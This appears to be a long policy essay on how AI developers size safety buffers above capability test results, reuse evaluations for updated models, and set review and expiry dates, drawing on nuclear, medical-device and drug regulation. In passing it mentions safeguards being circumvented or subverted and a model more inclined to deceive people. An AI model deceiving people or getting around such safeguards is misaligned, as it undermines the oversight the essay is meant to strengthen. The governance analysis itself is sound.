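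The length of the wait affects the buffer more than the accuracy of the test does. Halving the test error would reduce the six-month buffer from 7.5x to 5.6x, while halving the wait would reduce it to 4.1x. The difference is larger for long waits, because expected growth then makes up most of the buffer and a more accurate test doesn't reduce that part.

A developer that knows its test understates a model's capability should add a separate allowance for that. If a small token budget caused the test to miss one doubling, as in the earlier example, the six-month buffer rises from 7.5x to 15x. Running the test again with the larger budget would be less burdensome than doubling the buffer.

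The 5% chance that a model has crossed the threshold unnoticed is also a choice, and it may be too lenient for catastrophic risks, though most such crossings might do no harm. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the risks that other industries tolerate. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, the maximum tolerated frequency ranged from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. If an unnoticed crossing had a 1% chance of causing such an event within a year, a 5% chance of a crossing would mean a risk of one in 2,000 a year, five times the most lenient of these limits. Meeting that limit would require cutting the chance of an unnoticed crossing to 1%, which would raise the six-month buffer from 7.5x to about 11x, even with a doubling time of four months.

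The bell curve is a doubtful assumption at such low probabilities. For example, suppose there is a 5% chance that someone publishes a scaffold worth two doublings during the six months. The risk with a 7.5x buffer then rises from 5% to about 8.5%. A developer could widen the buffer to cover this, but retesting as soon as such a scaffold appears would be better.

### Guard bands and factors of ten

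People who inspect manufactured goods have long dealt with part of this problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) in 2012, describes how to decide whether an item meets a limit when the measurement is uncertain. The simplest rule is to accept any item that measures within the limit. For an item that measures almost exactly at the limit, this rule can be wrong up to half the time.

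To reduce that risk, inspectors can use a guard band, a strip next to the limit where they reject items that seem to pass. In the guide's example, a metal container must withstand 490 kilopascals, measured with a standard uncertainty of 8.6. A common guard band is twice the uncertainty, here 17.2, so the inspector would accept only measurements of at least 507.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a wrong acceptance is then at most 2.3%. The container measured 509.7 and would pass.

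The term z·s(τ) in the buffer formula is a guard band. The formula adds μτ because a model line improves over time, whereas a container is as strong when the inspector decides as it was when measured. A developer that applies an ordinary guard band to a year-old test result has allowed for error in the test but not for growth in capability since then.

Guard bands are also limited here because the guide assumes that the people measuring have already corrected for all significant systematic errors they know about. Poor elicitation is a systematic error, since it always pushes the result in the same direction. Widening the guard band because testers used too few tokens is a poor substitute for correcting the estimate.

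The guide also describes the opposite arrangement, guarded rejection, in which the acceptance limit lies outside the permitted range, so an item that measures slightly outside that range is still accepted. Amazon's policy, read literally, comes close to this arrangement, which protects the developer from unnecessary safeguards and leaves the public with more of the risk.

Toxicologists have less precise measurements and use round numbers. They typically start from the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals. They divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. A dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight becomes a limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. If an important study is missing, they may divide again, often by up to 10.

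Multiplying separate allowances in this way gives a larger buffer than the formula does. For Larch over six months, expected growth is a factor of 2.8, the allowance for test error is 2.2 and the allowance for uncertain growth is 1.75. Their product is about 11x, compared with 7.5x from the formula. The formula gives a smaller figure because it assumes that the errors are independent and so unlikely to be large at the same time. That assumption may fail. For example, a new scaffold could show both that the old test greatly underestimated ability and that ability is growing faster than expected.

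The extra factor for missing studies is the most useful idea to borrow. A developer could widen the buffer by a stated amount if it hasn't tested a fine-tuned version of the model, and by another if it hasn't tried large token budgets. It could then narrow the buffer again by running the missing tests. There is little data yet for choosing these factors, so the first ones would be conventions, like a round factor of 10.

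### The European safety margin

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin but leaves its size to the developer. The code is voluntary and gives companies a way to comply with their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, signatories define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model hasn't yet reached, and apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

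The margin must be "appropriate" and take into account three kinds of uncertainty:

- The source of the risk may change, for example because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because of poor elicitation. Signatories can also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
- The safeguards may fail because people get around them, switch them off or subvert them.

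The buffers described so far concern only how capable a model is, but the strength of its safeguards is uncertain too. A model already above a capability threshold has no capability buffer left, but its developer still needs a margin in case its filters are weaker than they seemed in testing.

Neither the code nor METR's template gives a number or formula for the margin. The template suggests a specific cyber threshold, an AI that can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, but its text on the margin mostly repeats the code's wording. METR offers the template as an example, not as its view of an ideal policy, so the omission may only reflect how the code is written.

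Signatories have to produce much of what they would need to calculate a buffer. They must estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached, and explain their assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it implies a rate of capability growth. If they also compare old estimates with later results, they can measure the test error instead of guessing it. For example, if retests with better methods have typically doubled a developer's earlier results, the developer has good reason to allow at least one doubling for missed ability.

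The code also requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office details of their margins and the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A useful condition would be that ability doubles faster than every four months, because the developer or the AI Office could later find that this had happened.

### Objections to buffers

One objection is that effective compute may not track how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested measuring effective compute through general performance, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model could get much better at hacking while hardly improving on such a measure. A developer that waited for a fourfold increase in effective compute would have missed the gain from fine-tuning in *Cyber-Zero*.

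This is a good reason not to measure distance from danger by effective compute. Effective compute can still help decide when to test, as long as it isn't the only trigger. METR suggests testing at other points too, such as after each round of further training, before giving a model new tools, and when it shows new abilities on standard benchmarks. The developer can then measure the buffer with a test in the dangerous field itself. This only partly answers the objection because, as METR notes, benchmark scores don't map clearly onto the capacity for real-world harm.

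Wide buffers also cause false alarms. According to OIML's guide, inspectors who move the acceptance limit to reduce wrong acceptances will reject more good items. With a 25x buffer, Larch's developer would have to act at 39 minutes. If ability doubled every four months, the model line would typically take another year and a half to reach 16 hours. Withholding a useful product for that long would be expensive, and staff who see repeated false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

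The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. A 25x buffer is hard to defend if the alarm triggers a ban, but a wide buffer does little harm if it triggers a better test, because a false alarm then takes a few weeks of work. Google starts by examining the model more closely. Anthropic was stricter in 2023 and would pause training first if the next level of protection wasn't ready, but it also allowed cheap early tests, such as multiple-choice questions, to decide whether a more thorough one was necessary. A developer can therefore use a wide buffer for further testing and a narrower one for restrictions, although the narrower one must still leave time for that testing.

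The most worrying objection is that developers can raise an alert threshold when it becomes inconvenient. As part of its response to an alert, Google may update the threshold if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Under a similar provision in its 2023 policy, Anthropic would write new tests if a triggered test turned out to be too conservative, with a buffer of more than 6x, and the model wasn't close to the next danger level. In both cases, the company decides whether its own alarm was false when it has an incentive to conclude that it was.

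Some alarms are false, however, and people will eventually ignore a threshold that nobody may correct. As a safeguard, Anthropic had to revise its published policy before training continued. The revision required approval by its board after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anderson-Samways and colleagues also wanted outside scrutiny of Anthropic's test methods and individual results, and wanted it earlier than Anthropic proposed.

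The buffer formula suggests that an alert threshold should go up only if one of the formula's inputs has changed. If Larch's developer commits to testing every three months instead of every six, the buffer can shrink from 7.5x to 4.1x and the alert threshold can rise from 2.1 to 3.9 hours. A more accurate test or good evidence of slower progress would also justify some increase. A model scoring 2.5 hours shortly before its planned release would not be a reason to raise the threshold.

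Developers can also make the buffer look wider by raising the capability threshold, although the model is no safer. This is easier if the threshold depends on a comparison. Anthropic's tentative threshold for its fourth safety level was the point at which AI would become the main source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues objected that estimates of the risk without AI vary and can change, so companies could pick the one that suits them. They preferred a fixed limit on the additional risk from AI. In 2023, Anthropic ruled out one way to shift the baseline for its safety levels by excluding other companies' language models, so a competitor's dangerous release could not make Anthropic's models look safer.

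## When an old evaluation can cover a changed or new model

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it could develop and deploy better models more often than ever. Thorough evaluations take time, and a tight schedule can make them worse. In 2024, Anthropic stopped requiring tests every three months because its teams were prioritizing frequent evaluations over comprehensive testing and better methods. Developers therefore need a way to decide when a test of one model can support the release of another.

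The argument usually goes like this:

1. The earlier model was acceptable.
2. The new model is not materially more capable.
3. The ways people can use the new model are no riskier, and its safeguards are at least as good.
4. Therefore, the new model is acceptable.

The conclusion follows only if two further conditions hold. The earlier model must have been acceptable by some margin, because a model that is "not materially more capable" may still be slightly more capable. The outside world must also be no more dangerous than it was when the developer accepted the earlier model.

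### Where the argument can fail

A mistake in the earlier model's evaluation carries over to every later model whose release relies on that evaluation. In the earlier example, the January evaluation missed half of Larch's ability because the token budget was too small. If the developer then releases Larch 2 because it is no better than Larch, the developer relies on the same underestimate without rerunning the faulty test.

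If evaluators test both models side by side with current methods, the difference between the scores is usually more reliable than either score alone, because broken tasks and clumsy prompts affect both. But some errors affect one model more than the other. A small token budget, for example, probably hides more of the new model's ability than of the old one's, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to achieve more at large budgets.

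What the developer has to show also depends on why the earlier model was accepted. If the earlier model lacked a dangerous ability, the developer has to show that the new model also lacks it. If the earlier model had the ability but filters blocked misuse, comparing the two models' abilities is of little help, and the developer has to show that the filters work on the new model. If nobody tested the earlier model, the developer has no earlier result to apply to the new one.

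Developers can also wrongly conclude from a small test that two models are equally capable. Suppose an old model and a new one each solve 20 of 50 hacking tasks. If the attempts are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 10 percentage points. The new model could be 16 points better and still have a one in twenty chance of scoring no higher than the old one. Ruling out a 10-point gain with the same confidence would require about 130 tasks.

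Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is no worse than an established one. Before the trial, they choose the largest difference they would tolerate, and afterward they check whether the data rule out anything larger. An AI developer could do the same with capability gains.

Changes in how people can use a model may matter even if its abilities stay the same. OpenAI says its earlier reports can become inapplicable if, for example, it lets customers fine-tune a model, releases the weights, or adds significant new features. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic warned that safeguards might be unable to pass its attack tests if it released the weights or let untrusted users fine-tune a model without moderation. Google notes that small, private releases may be substantially less risky than large public ones. Approving a model for fifty trusted testers is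 therefore weak support for releasing it to everyone.

The argument is strongest when the new model is weaker than one the developer has already tested. OpenAI often makes smaller or cheaper models by distilling a larger one (training a model to imitate it) or quantizing it (storing its weights less precisely). If the original was below the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for these versions unless it has reason to believe their capability has increased significantly. It applies the same rule to fine-tuned versions, but the rule is more doubtful there, given how much fine-tuning helped the small model in *Cyber-Zero*.

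A weaker model can be more useful than a stronger one to an attacker with a fixed budget if it is cheaper to run. Suppose a large model succeeds at an attack half the time, while a small one succeeds a fifth of the time at a tenth of the price. The attacker can make ten attempts with the small model for the price of one with the large model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The extra attempts only help an attacker who can tell which one worked.

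### How developers decide whether a change is material

Anthropic's 2025 policy had the most exact test. Staff first did a preliminary assessment of each new model, and of existing models as needed. A model needed no further testing if it was below both the 4x limit on effective compute and the six-month limit on accumulated improvements, though the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a comprehensive assessment. The officer could also limit further training to less than the usual 4x if an earlier assessment had put the model just below a threshold.

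By version 3.4, in 2026, Anthropic no longer used a number. It now publishes a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than all those covered by its earlier public analyses. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than those earlier models. These analyses are called off-cycle updates because they come between Anthropic's regular risk reports.

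The 2026 rule is broader in one respect, because the analysis also covers a model's propensities, or how it tends to behave. A model that is no more capable than its predecessor could still be more dangerous if it is more inclined to deceive people. But Anthropic doesn't define "significantly more capable", so outsiders can't easily tell whether it should have published an update. The rule requires an analysis but no particular set of tests.

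Google may skip its full assessment for some low-risk releases, such as to a small group of trusted testers. A later version of an assessed model needs another one if it meets two conditions:

- It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
- Google believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

To check the first condition, Google looks at a version's origin, size, general benchmark performance and the kinds of data it handles, such as text or images. For the second, it may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. Tying the decision to the original reasons is sensible, since a large improvement in translation may not affect why Google considered the cyber risk acceptable. It also gives Google a lot of discretion. Because both conditions depend on a capability gain, new tools or a much larger audience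 would not by themselves trigger a full assessment under this test, although Google can revise its risk assessments after release.

OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, if no existing safeguards report addresses the associated risks. Examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release externally, changes in use that undermine its earlier reports, and minor updates with unexpectedly significant gains. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

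An existing safeguards report can cover a new model that reaches the same threshold. OpenAI expects that most deployments will need few new safeguards or stress tests. That expectation is reasonable for a filter that works separately from the model, but less so for refusals, which depend on the new model's training.

The EU's code of practice has a separate category for such cases. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, allow lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one that has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk:

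- It must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer must know of no other difference, for example in architecture or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes at once, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it does most of the safety work on Opus. The argument for applying one model's evaluation to others is strongest in this case, because the tested model is the most capable of the three.

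### Small steps

A developer can keep each change within a sensible limit and still end up with a model very different from the one it tested. Suppose Larch's developer orders a full evaluation only when a new release can complete jobs at least 4 times as long as the previous release could. If each release can complete jobs only 1.6 times as long, none triggers an evaluation, even though the gains compound.

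| Release | Longest reliable job | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last fully tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch (fully tested) | 2 hours | – | – |
| Larch 2 | 3.2 hours | 1.6x | 1.6x |
| Larch 3 | 5.1 hours | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| Larch 4 | 8.2 hours | 1.6x | 4.1x |

If the developer compares each model with the previous release, it never orders another full evaluation, and two releases later the model line reaches 21 hours, past the 16-hour capability threshold. If it compares each model with the last fully tested one, Larch 4 triggers an evaluation while the line is still below the threshold.

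A 4x limit can be unsafe even when the gain is measured from the right base. Larch started three doublings below its threshold, so a 4x gain leaves one doubling. A model that started at 6 hours would cross the threshold with a gain of 2.7x, and the developer would order no evaluation because the gain was below 4x. The allowed gain has to fit within the remaining margin, which is why Anthropic's officer needed the power to set a lower limit.

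| Policy | Base for the comparison | Would three 1.6x steps trigger a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | The last model that had a comprehensive assessment | Yes, at the third step |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All models whose risks Anthropic has analysed in public | Not necessarily |
| Google, 2026 | The last version that had a full assessment | Yes, if Google thinks the total gain could undermine its earlier reasons |
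| OpenAI, 2025 | Mainly the capability threshold; none stated for minor updates | Yes for new frontier models; uncertain for minor updates |
| EU code of practice | A reference model, normally fully assessed | Yes, probably at the first step |

The weak point in Anthropic's 2026 rule is that a system card, the document developers publish with a model's release, can count as public analysis. If every card includes thorough new tests, comparing the next model with the latest one works well. But a developer could use a card mainly to argue that a model is no riskier than its predecessor, then use that model as the base for comparison in the next card. The regular risk reports, which cover all publicly deployed models, limit how long such a chain of comparisons could grow.

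OpenAI's approach would be better than any comparison with an earlier model if the company always knew how far each model was from the threshold. But it has to judge whether a model could plausibly reach the threshold before running the tests that would help it decide. The wording on minor updates is also a problem, because a 1.6x gain is no longer unexpected if every update brings one.

A new product name matters less. Google treats versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. METR quotes a similar European Commission guideline, which treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under either rule, a model's name doesn't determine whether it counts as new or whether a change requires reassessment.

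### Changes at nuclear plants

American nuclear regulators have dealt with the same question for decades. A power plant's operator makes many changes to it during its life and can't wait for government approval of each one. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, allows the operator to make some changes without approval.

The baseline is the plant's safety analysis report, a long document that describes the plant, the accidents it might have and the methods used to analyse them. The operator compares each proposed change with this document. As the rule stood in 2025, the operator needed approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence or do any of the following:

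- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- create the possibility of a different type of accident
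- create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from a method of analysis described in the report

The rule on methods would be especially useful for AI. A developer that changes its model and its tests at the same time can't tell how much of a difference in results comes from each, and METR's switch to new tasks showed that changing the tests alone can affect the results. Under a similar rule, the developer would need outside approval for a new test unless that test gave essentially the same results or stricter ones.

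Small changes can also add up under the nuclear rule, because the safety report incorporates earlier changes and so the baseline moves. Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000 partly solves this for radiation doses. Among other conditions, a change counts as minimal only if it uses up no more than 10% of the margin between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Since each permitted change leaves at least 90% of the remaining margin, seven such changes can use up just over half of the original margin (0.9⁷ is 0.48), but no number of them can use up all of it.

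Larch has a margin of three doublings, so 10% of it is 0.3 doublings, or a gain of about 1.23x. Larch 2's gain of 1.6x exceeds that, so it would need approval at once. Unlike a fixed 4x limit, the allowed gain would shrink as the model line approached the threshold.

Operators must keep a written evaluation of each change they make under this rule and send the NRC summaries at least every two years. NRC inspectors check some of the evaluations, which matters because the written baseline may be wrong. In the 1990s, the NRC found that the Millstone plant in Connecticut had been refuelling in a way that its safety report didn't describe. Even a careful evaluation based on that report would have compared changes with an inaccurate description of the plant.

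### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to AI-enabled medical devices before the manufacturer has made them. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on AI-enabled devices in December 2024. Manufacturers submit the plan with their application to sell the device. It has three parts:

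1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method, the performance the device must reach and the way updates will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, as long as the software still finds a stated share of strokes in a separate set of scans and doesn't raise more false alarms. The company can release an update that meets these conditions without another application. The plan doesn't cover an update that fails them, or one that adds tumour detection.

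The law also prevents one series of planned updates from becoming the starting point for another. Manufacturers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes.

The manufacturer chooses the pass mark before it has a finished update to sell, which is the main advantage over the nuclear rule. If an AI developer decides whether a gain is "material" after training a promising model, it has a strong incentive to decide that it isn't.

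### How much of this AI developers have

Both systems depend on a documented baseline, records of each decision and someone outside the company who can inspect them. AI developers have some of these. OpenAI compiles capability and safeguards reports that could serve as baselines, and Google compares later versions of a model with a specific version it has fully assessed. Anthropic commits to keep its safeguards in line with its latest risk report or to track and report noteworthy deviations. Signatories of the EU code must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

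Outside inspection is the weakest part. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether its conclusions were right. At OpenAI, an internal group decides whether the framework covers a model. In Europe, the AI Office receives reports from signatories, but the "similarly safe or safer" category removes other outside checks. In METR's template, a developer doesn't have to give independent evaluators access to such a model, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it doesn't have to publish summaries either. These exemptions apply when the developer's own comparison has replaced part of the usual work, so an outside check of that comparison would be especially valuable, and it would cost much less than a full evaluation.

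A harder problem with copying either system is that a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose and no complete list of possible misuses. A nuclear operator, by contrast, has a list of analysed accidents, and the stroke software has one intended use and scans with known answers. A developer can still write a narrow plan for the dangers it has identified, but the plan gives little guidance on the others.

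Larch's developer, for example, could name the January model as the permanent base for its cyber decision. The plan could allow updates for speed, accuracy and new languages, and require each version to take the January tests and the best current ones. The developer would need a new full evaluation if a version exceeded 3 hours, or before allowing fine-tuning or unattended work in customers' networks. It would first have to add enough tasks to the January test to distinguish 2 hours from 3, because with the error assumed earlier, a model measured at 2 hours could easily have a true level of 3.

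## Review dates, expiry dates and missed tests

The plan for Larch covers changes the developer makes. Between those changes, customers can still learn to get more out of the model while nobody tests it, so the permission also needs a date. A review date is the day by which the developer must look at the decision again. An expiry date is the day the permission lapses unless the developer renews it. The developer can also list events that trigger a review, such as a serious incident or a much better scaffold.

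### How each one fails alone

Suppose Larch's developer relies only on a review date of July 1. If staff skip the review, Larch stays on sale. They could also hold the review on time, reread the January report, find no mistakes and sign it again without learning anything about what Larch can do in July. And if someone publishes a powerful scaffold in February, the review comes five months late.

If a permission expires on July 1, a developer that skips the review has to take its product off the market. But the expiry date offers no more protection in February than a review date does, and it can take a harmless model away from customers because the testing team was short of staff. Expiry dates are a worse fit for restrictions, because when a restriction expires, a model or function becomes available even though nobody has shown that it's safe.

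A trigger listed in January can work in February, but only if somebody notices the event. Hundreds of customers may each find a small improvement without ever producing anything that looks like an event. The list also leaves out any event that its writers didn't foresee.

The obvious remedy is to combine a date with triggers and act on whichever comes first. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) does this for a developer's safety framework as a whole. Signatories assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it is no longer adequate or that they aren't following it. In the assessment, they must also consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months.

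### The AI calendar

Several rules now put dates on AI developers' safety work. None of them automatically takes a model off the market when a date passes.

| Rule | Interval | Does it require a new test? | If the developer misses the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | 3 to 6 months | No | The policy states no consequence |
| EU code, model reports | 6 months for the most capable models, with exemptions | It requires a new risk assessment, which can reuse old tests that are still appropriate | The Commission can investigate and, at the extreme, recall a model |
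| California's SB 53, framework review | 1 year | No | A fine is possible, but may not apply to a missed review |
| Illinois's SB 315, outside audit | 1 year, from 2028 | Probably not | Fines |

Anthropic must include capability evaluations of every publicly deployed model in its risk reports, but the policy doesn't require them to be new. A report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If the next report follows six months later, the latest public account can be seven months old by then, and the tests in it older still. A model line that doubles in ability every four months would improve by a factor of 3.4 in seven months.

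The reports do reopen some decisions. In them, Anthropic must discuss whether its decisions to put certain high-risk models into internal use between reports still appear reasonable given what it has learned since. Separate off-cycle updates cover some new models. If a report is late, employees can file a noncompliance complaint, and outside reviewers should notice during their yearly review of procedures. California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, but Anthropic covers its state-law duties in separate documents, so a fine for a late risk report would probably depend on whether those documents also promise timely reports.

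The EU code comes closest to requiring fresh evidence. An updated model report has to rest on the full process of identifying, analysing and judging the risks, although signatories needn't repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. They can skip the six-monthly update in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting (such as its tools) haven't changed since the last report.
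- They will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk they have identified.

The first exemption suits a fixed model, but the developer has to know that the model's capabilities haven't changed, which is hard without a test. The second could cause problems if a planned release is delayed, because the code doesn't specify what happens then. A developer that has paused its releases can't use the second exemption, so its existing models still need their updates while staff are busy with whatever caused the pause.

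Event triggers fill part of this gap. Signatories must update a model report, whatever the date, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk. The code's examples include new tools, more computing power at run time, incidents or near misses involving a similar model, and much better evaluation methods. The discovery that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken could be a trigger for a developer whose case depended on that test. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the assessment before releasing the changed version. For other triggers, the deadline is only "a reasonable amount of time".

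A developer that can't deliver a report on time can get up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it submits an interim report with its reasons for accepting the risk. The extension covers only the report, so the developer still has to do the assessment before release. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

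The AI Office will also review the code itself at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked for emergency updates as well, which could take effect immediately in exceptional cases.

California's law requires less. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". They must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They must also send the state a summary of any assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. None of these duties requires a developer to test a model again.

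The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. These duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers developers that fail to publish or send a required document or fail to follow their own framework. It isn't clear that skipping the yearly review counts as either, unless the developer's framework promises the review.

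Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, beginning in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, auditors examine the risks of models and the measures against them. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit "of compliance" with the law's section on frameworks, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds an assessment of the developer's internal controls.

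The quoted wording fits the narrower reading better. If that reading is correct, an auditor could truthfully report that a developer complied fully, even if the developer's framework lets it rely on a two-year-old test. The audit would still show whether the developer kept to the dates it set for itself. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These amounts are uncertain, because a vendor's summary is weak evidence for a legal penalty.

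### How drug companies choose an expiry date

None of these rules explains why its interval is three months, six months or a year. Drug companies, by contrast, have to justify expiry dates with data. The main guideline for evaluating that data is ICH Q1E, which dates from 2003 and comes from a body in which drug regulators and companies agree on technical standards.

A company stores samples from several batches under normal conditions and tests them at intervals. It also keeps some at 40°C for six months, which speeds up most of the chemical changes that would spoil the drug. It can then claim a shelf life somewhat longer than the period it has observed. For a product kept at room temperature, the limits depend on how the samples fared:

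- If the heat causes no significant change, the shelf life can be up to twice the period covered by the normal-storage data, but no more than 12 months beyond it.
- If the samples change significantly at 40°C but not under milder heat, the limit is 1.5 times the period, and no more than 6 months beyond it.
- If they also change significantly under the milder heat, the company can't extrapolate at all.

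If the drug weakens measurably over time, the company also fits a line to the results and draws a 95% confidence limit around it. The shelf life can't extend past the point where that limit crosses the minimum acceptable strength. Suppose a company has 18 months of data and the limit crosses the minimum at 33 months. Doubling the data period gives 36 months and adding 12 months to it gives 30. The lowest of the three figures applies, so the expiry date is at most 30 months after manufacture. The company keeps testing after approval and can ask for a longer shelf life once it has more data. In 2025, ICH released a draft of a single guideline to replace Q1E and several related ones, and the draft also limits extrapolation.

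An AI developer could borrow the idea that a permission shouldn't run far beyond the period of observation. If it had retested an unchanged model after three and six months and found little growth, it could reasonably wait another six months. A newly released model has no such record, so its first interval should be short. The nearest equivalent to storage at 40°C is to test the model with much larger token budgets and more fine-tuning than most users can afford today. That shows roughly what ordinary users may get out of the model when those things are cheaper, but it can't show the effect of a technique that nobody has invented.

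### How cautious expiry dates can be

The US government stockpiles medicines for wars and emergencies, and throwing them away on the printed expiry date is expensive. In 1986, the Department of Defense and the FDA set up the Shelf Life Extension Program to find out which ones were still good. The FDA tests samples from each lot. If they still meet the standard and seem likely to keep meeting it, the FDA gives the lot a later date and tests it again before then.

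*Stability Profiles of Drug Products Extended beyond Labeled Expiration Dates* (Lyon et al., 2006) analysed 3,005 lots of 122 products. It found that 88% of the lots qualified for at least one more year, with an average extension of 66 months. If an expiry date is meant only to mark when a drug stops working, the dates on most of these medicines were far too early.

These lots had been stored properly in their original containers, so the result doesn't apply to a bottle kept in a steamy bathroom. The extra time also varied widely from lot to lot. Lyon and colleagues concluded that only periodic testing of each lot could assure its quality, and that conclusion is more useful for AI than the 88% figure. An expired permission doesn't mean that a model is dangerous, and a retest may well justify renewing the permission, but a good result for one model is a poor reason to extend the dates of all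 the others.

The consequences of error also differ, since a cautious expiry date on a medicine mostly wastes money. A newly published paper can make a safe model unsafe within a week, even if the model itself hasn't changed, whereas it has no effect on a medicine's chemistry.

### Lengthening the interval after a pass

Laboratories that use scales and thermometers often adjust the interval between calibrations over time. ILAC-G24, guidance from OIML and an international association of laboratory accreditation bodies, describes several methods. In the simplest, called the staircase, the laboratory compares an instrument's error with the maximum permitted error at each calibration. It lengthens the next interval if the error is within, for example, 80% of that maximum, and shortens it if the error is over the maximum.

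Suppose a scale is allowed an error of up to 10 grams. The laboratory would lengthen the interval between checks if the error were 6 grams, leave it unchanged at 9 grams, and shorten it at 12 grams.

For Larch, the developer could compare each retest with the growth it had expected. If it expected half a doubling in six months and found only a tenth of a doubling, it could wait longer before the next test. If it found a whole doubling, it should test again sooner, even though Larch was still below the threshold. This is deliberately stricter than the staircase, because an instrument that fails calibration has usually done limited harm, and the laboratory can recheck the measurements it made since the last good calibration. A developer whose model fails a retest should likewise search its usage records since the last good test, but it can't undo any attack it finds there.

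The staircase also bases each interval only on past progress. A model line that improved slowly for two years could have reached a 12-month interval just before progress sped up. A maximum interval would limit the damage.

### Missed tests at nuclear plants

Organisations will eventually miss a test date, however carefully they choose the interval. Operators of American nuclear plants, for example, must regularly test safety equipment such as pumps, valves and emergency generators. If an operator misses a test, the equipment is assumed by default not to meet the requirement, and the operator may have to shut down the reactor. Two provisions in the NRC's standard technical specifications soften this rule.

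The first, SR 3.0.2, allows 25% more time than the stated interval, so a test due every 4 weeks is still on time after 5. The extra time makes scheduling easier when a test comes due during other work or while the plant is in an unsuitable operating condition. Operators aren't supposed to use it repeatedly as a convenience.

The second, SR 3.0.3, applies once the operator discovers that it has missed even the extended date. It may then put off declaring that the equipment fails the requirement for 24 hours or for one full test interval, whichever is longer, so that it can do the test. The conditions are strict:

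1. The operator must reasonably expect the equipment to pass.
2. If the delay exceeds 24 hours, the operator must evaluate the risk and manage it.
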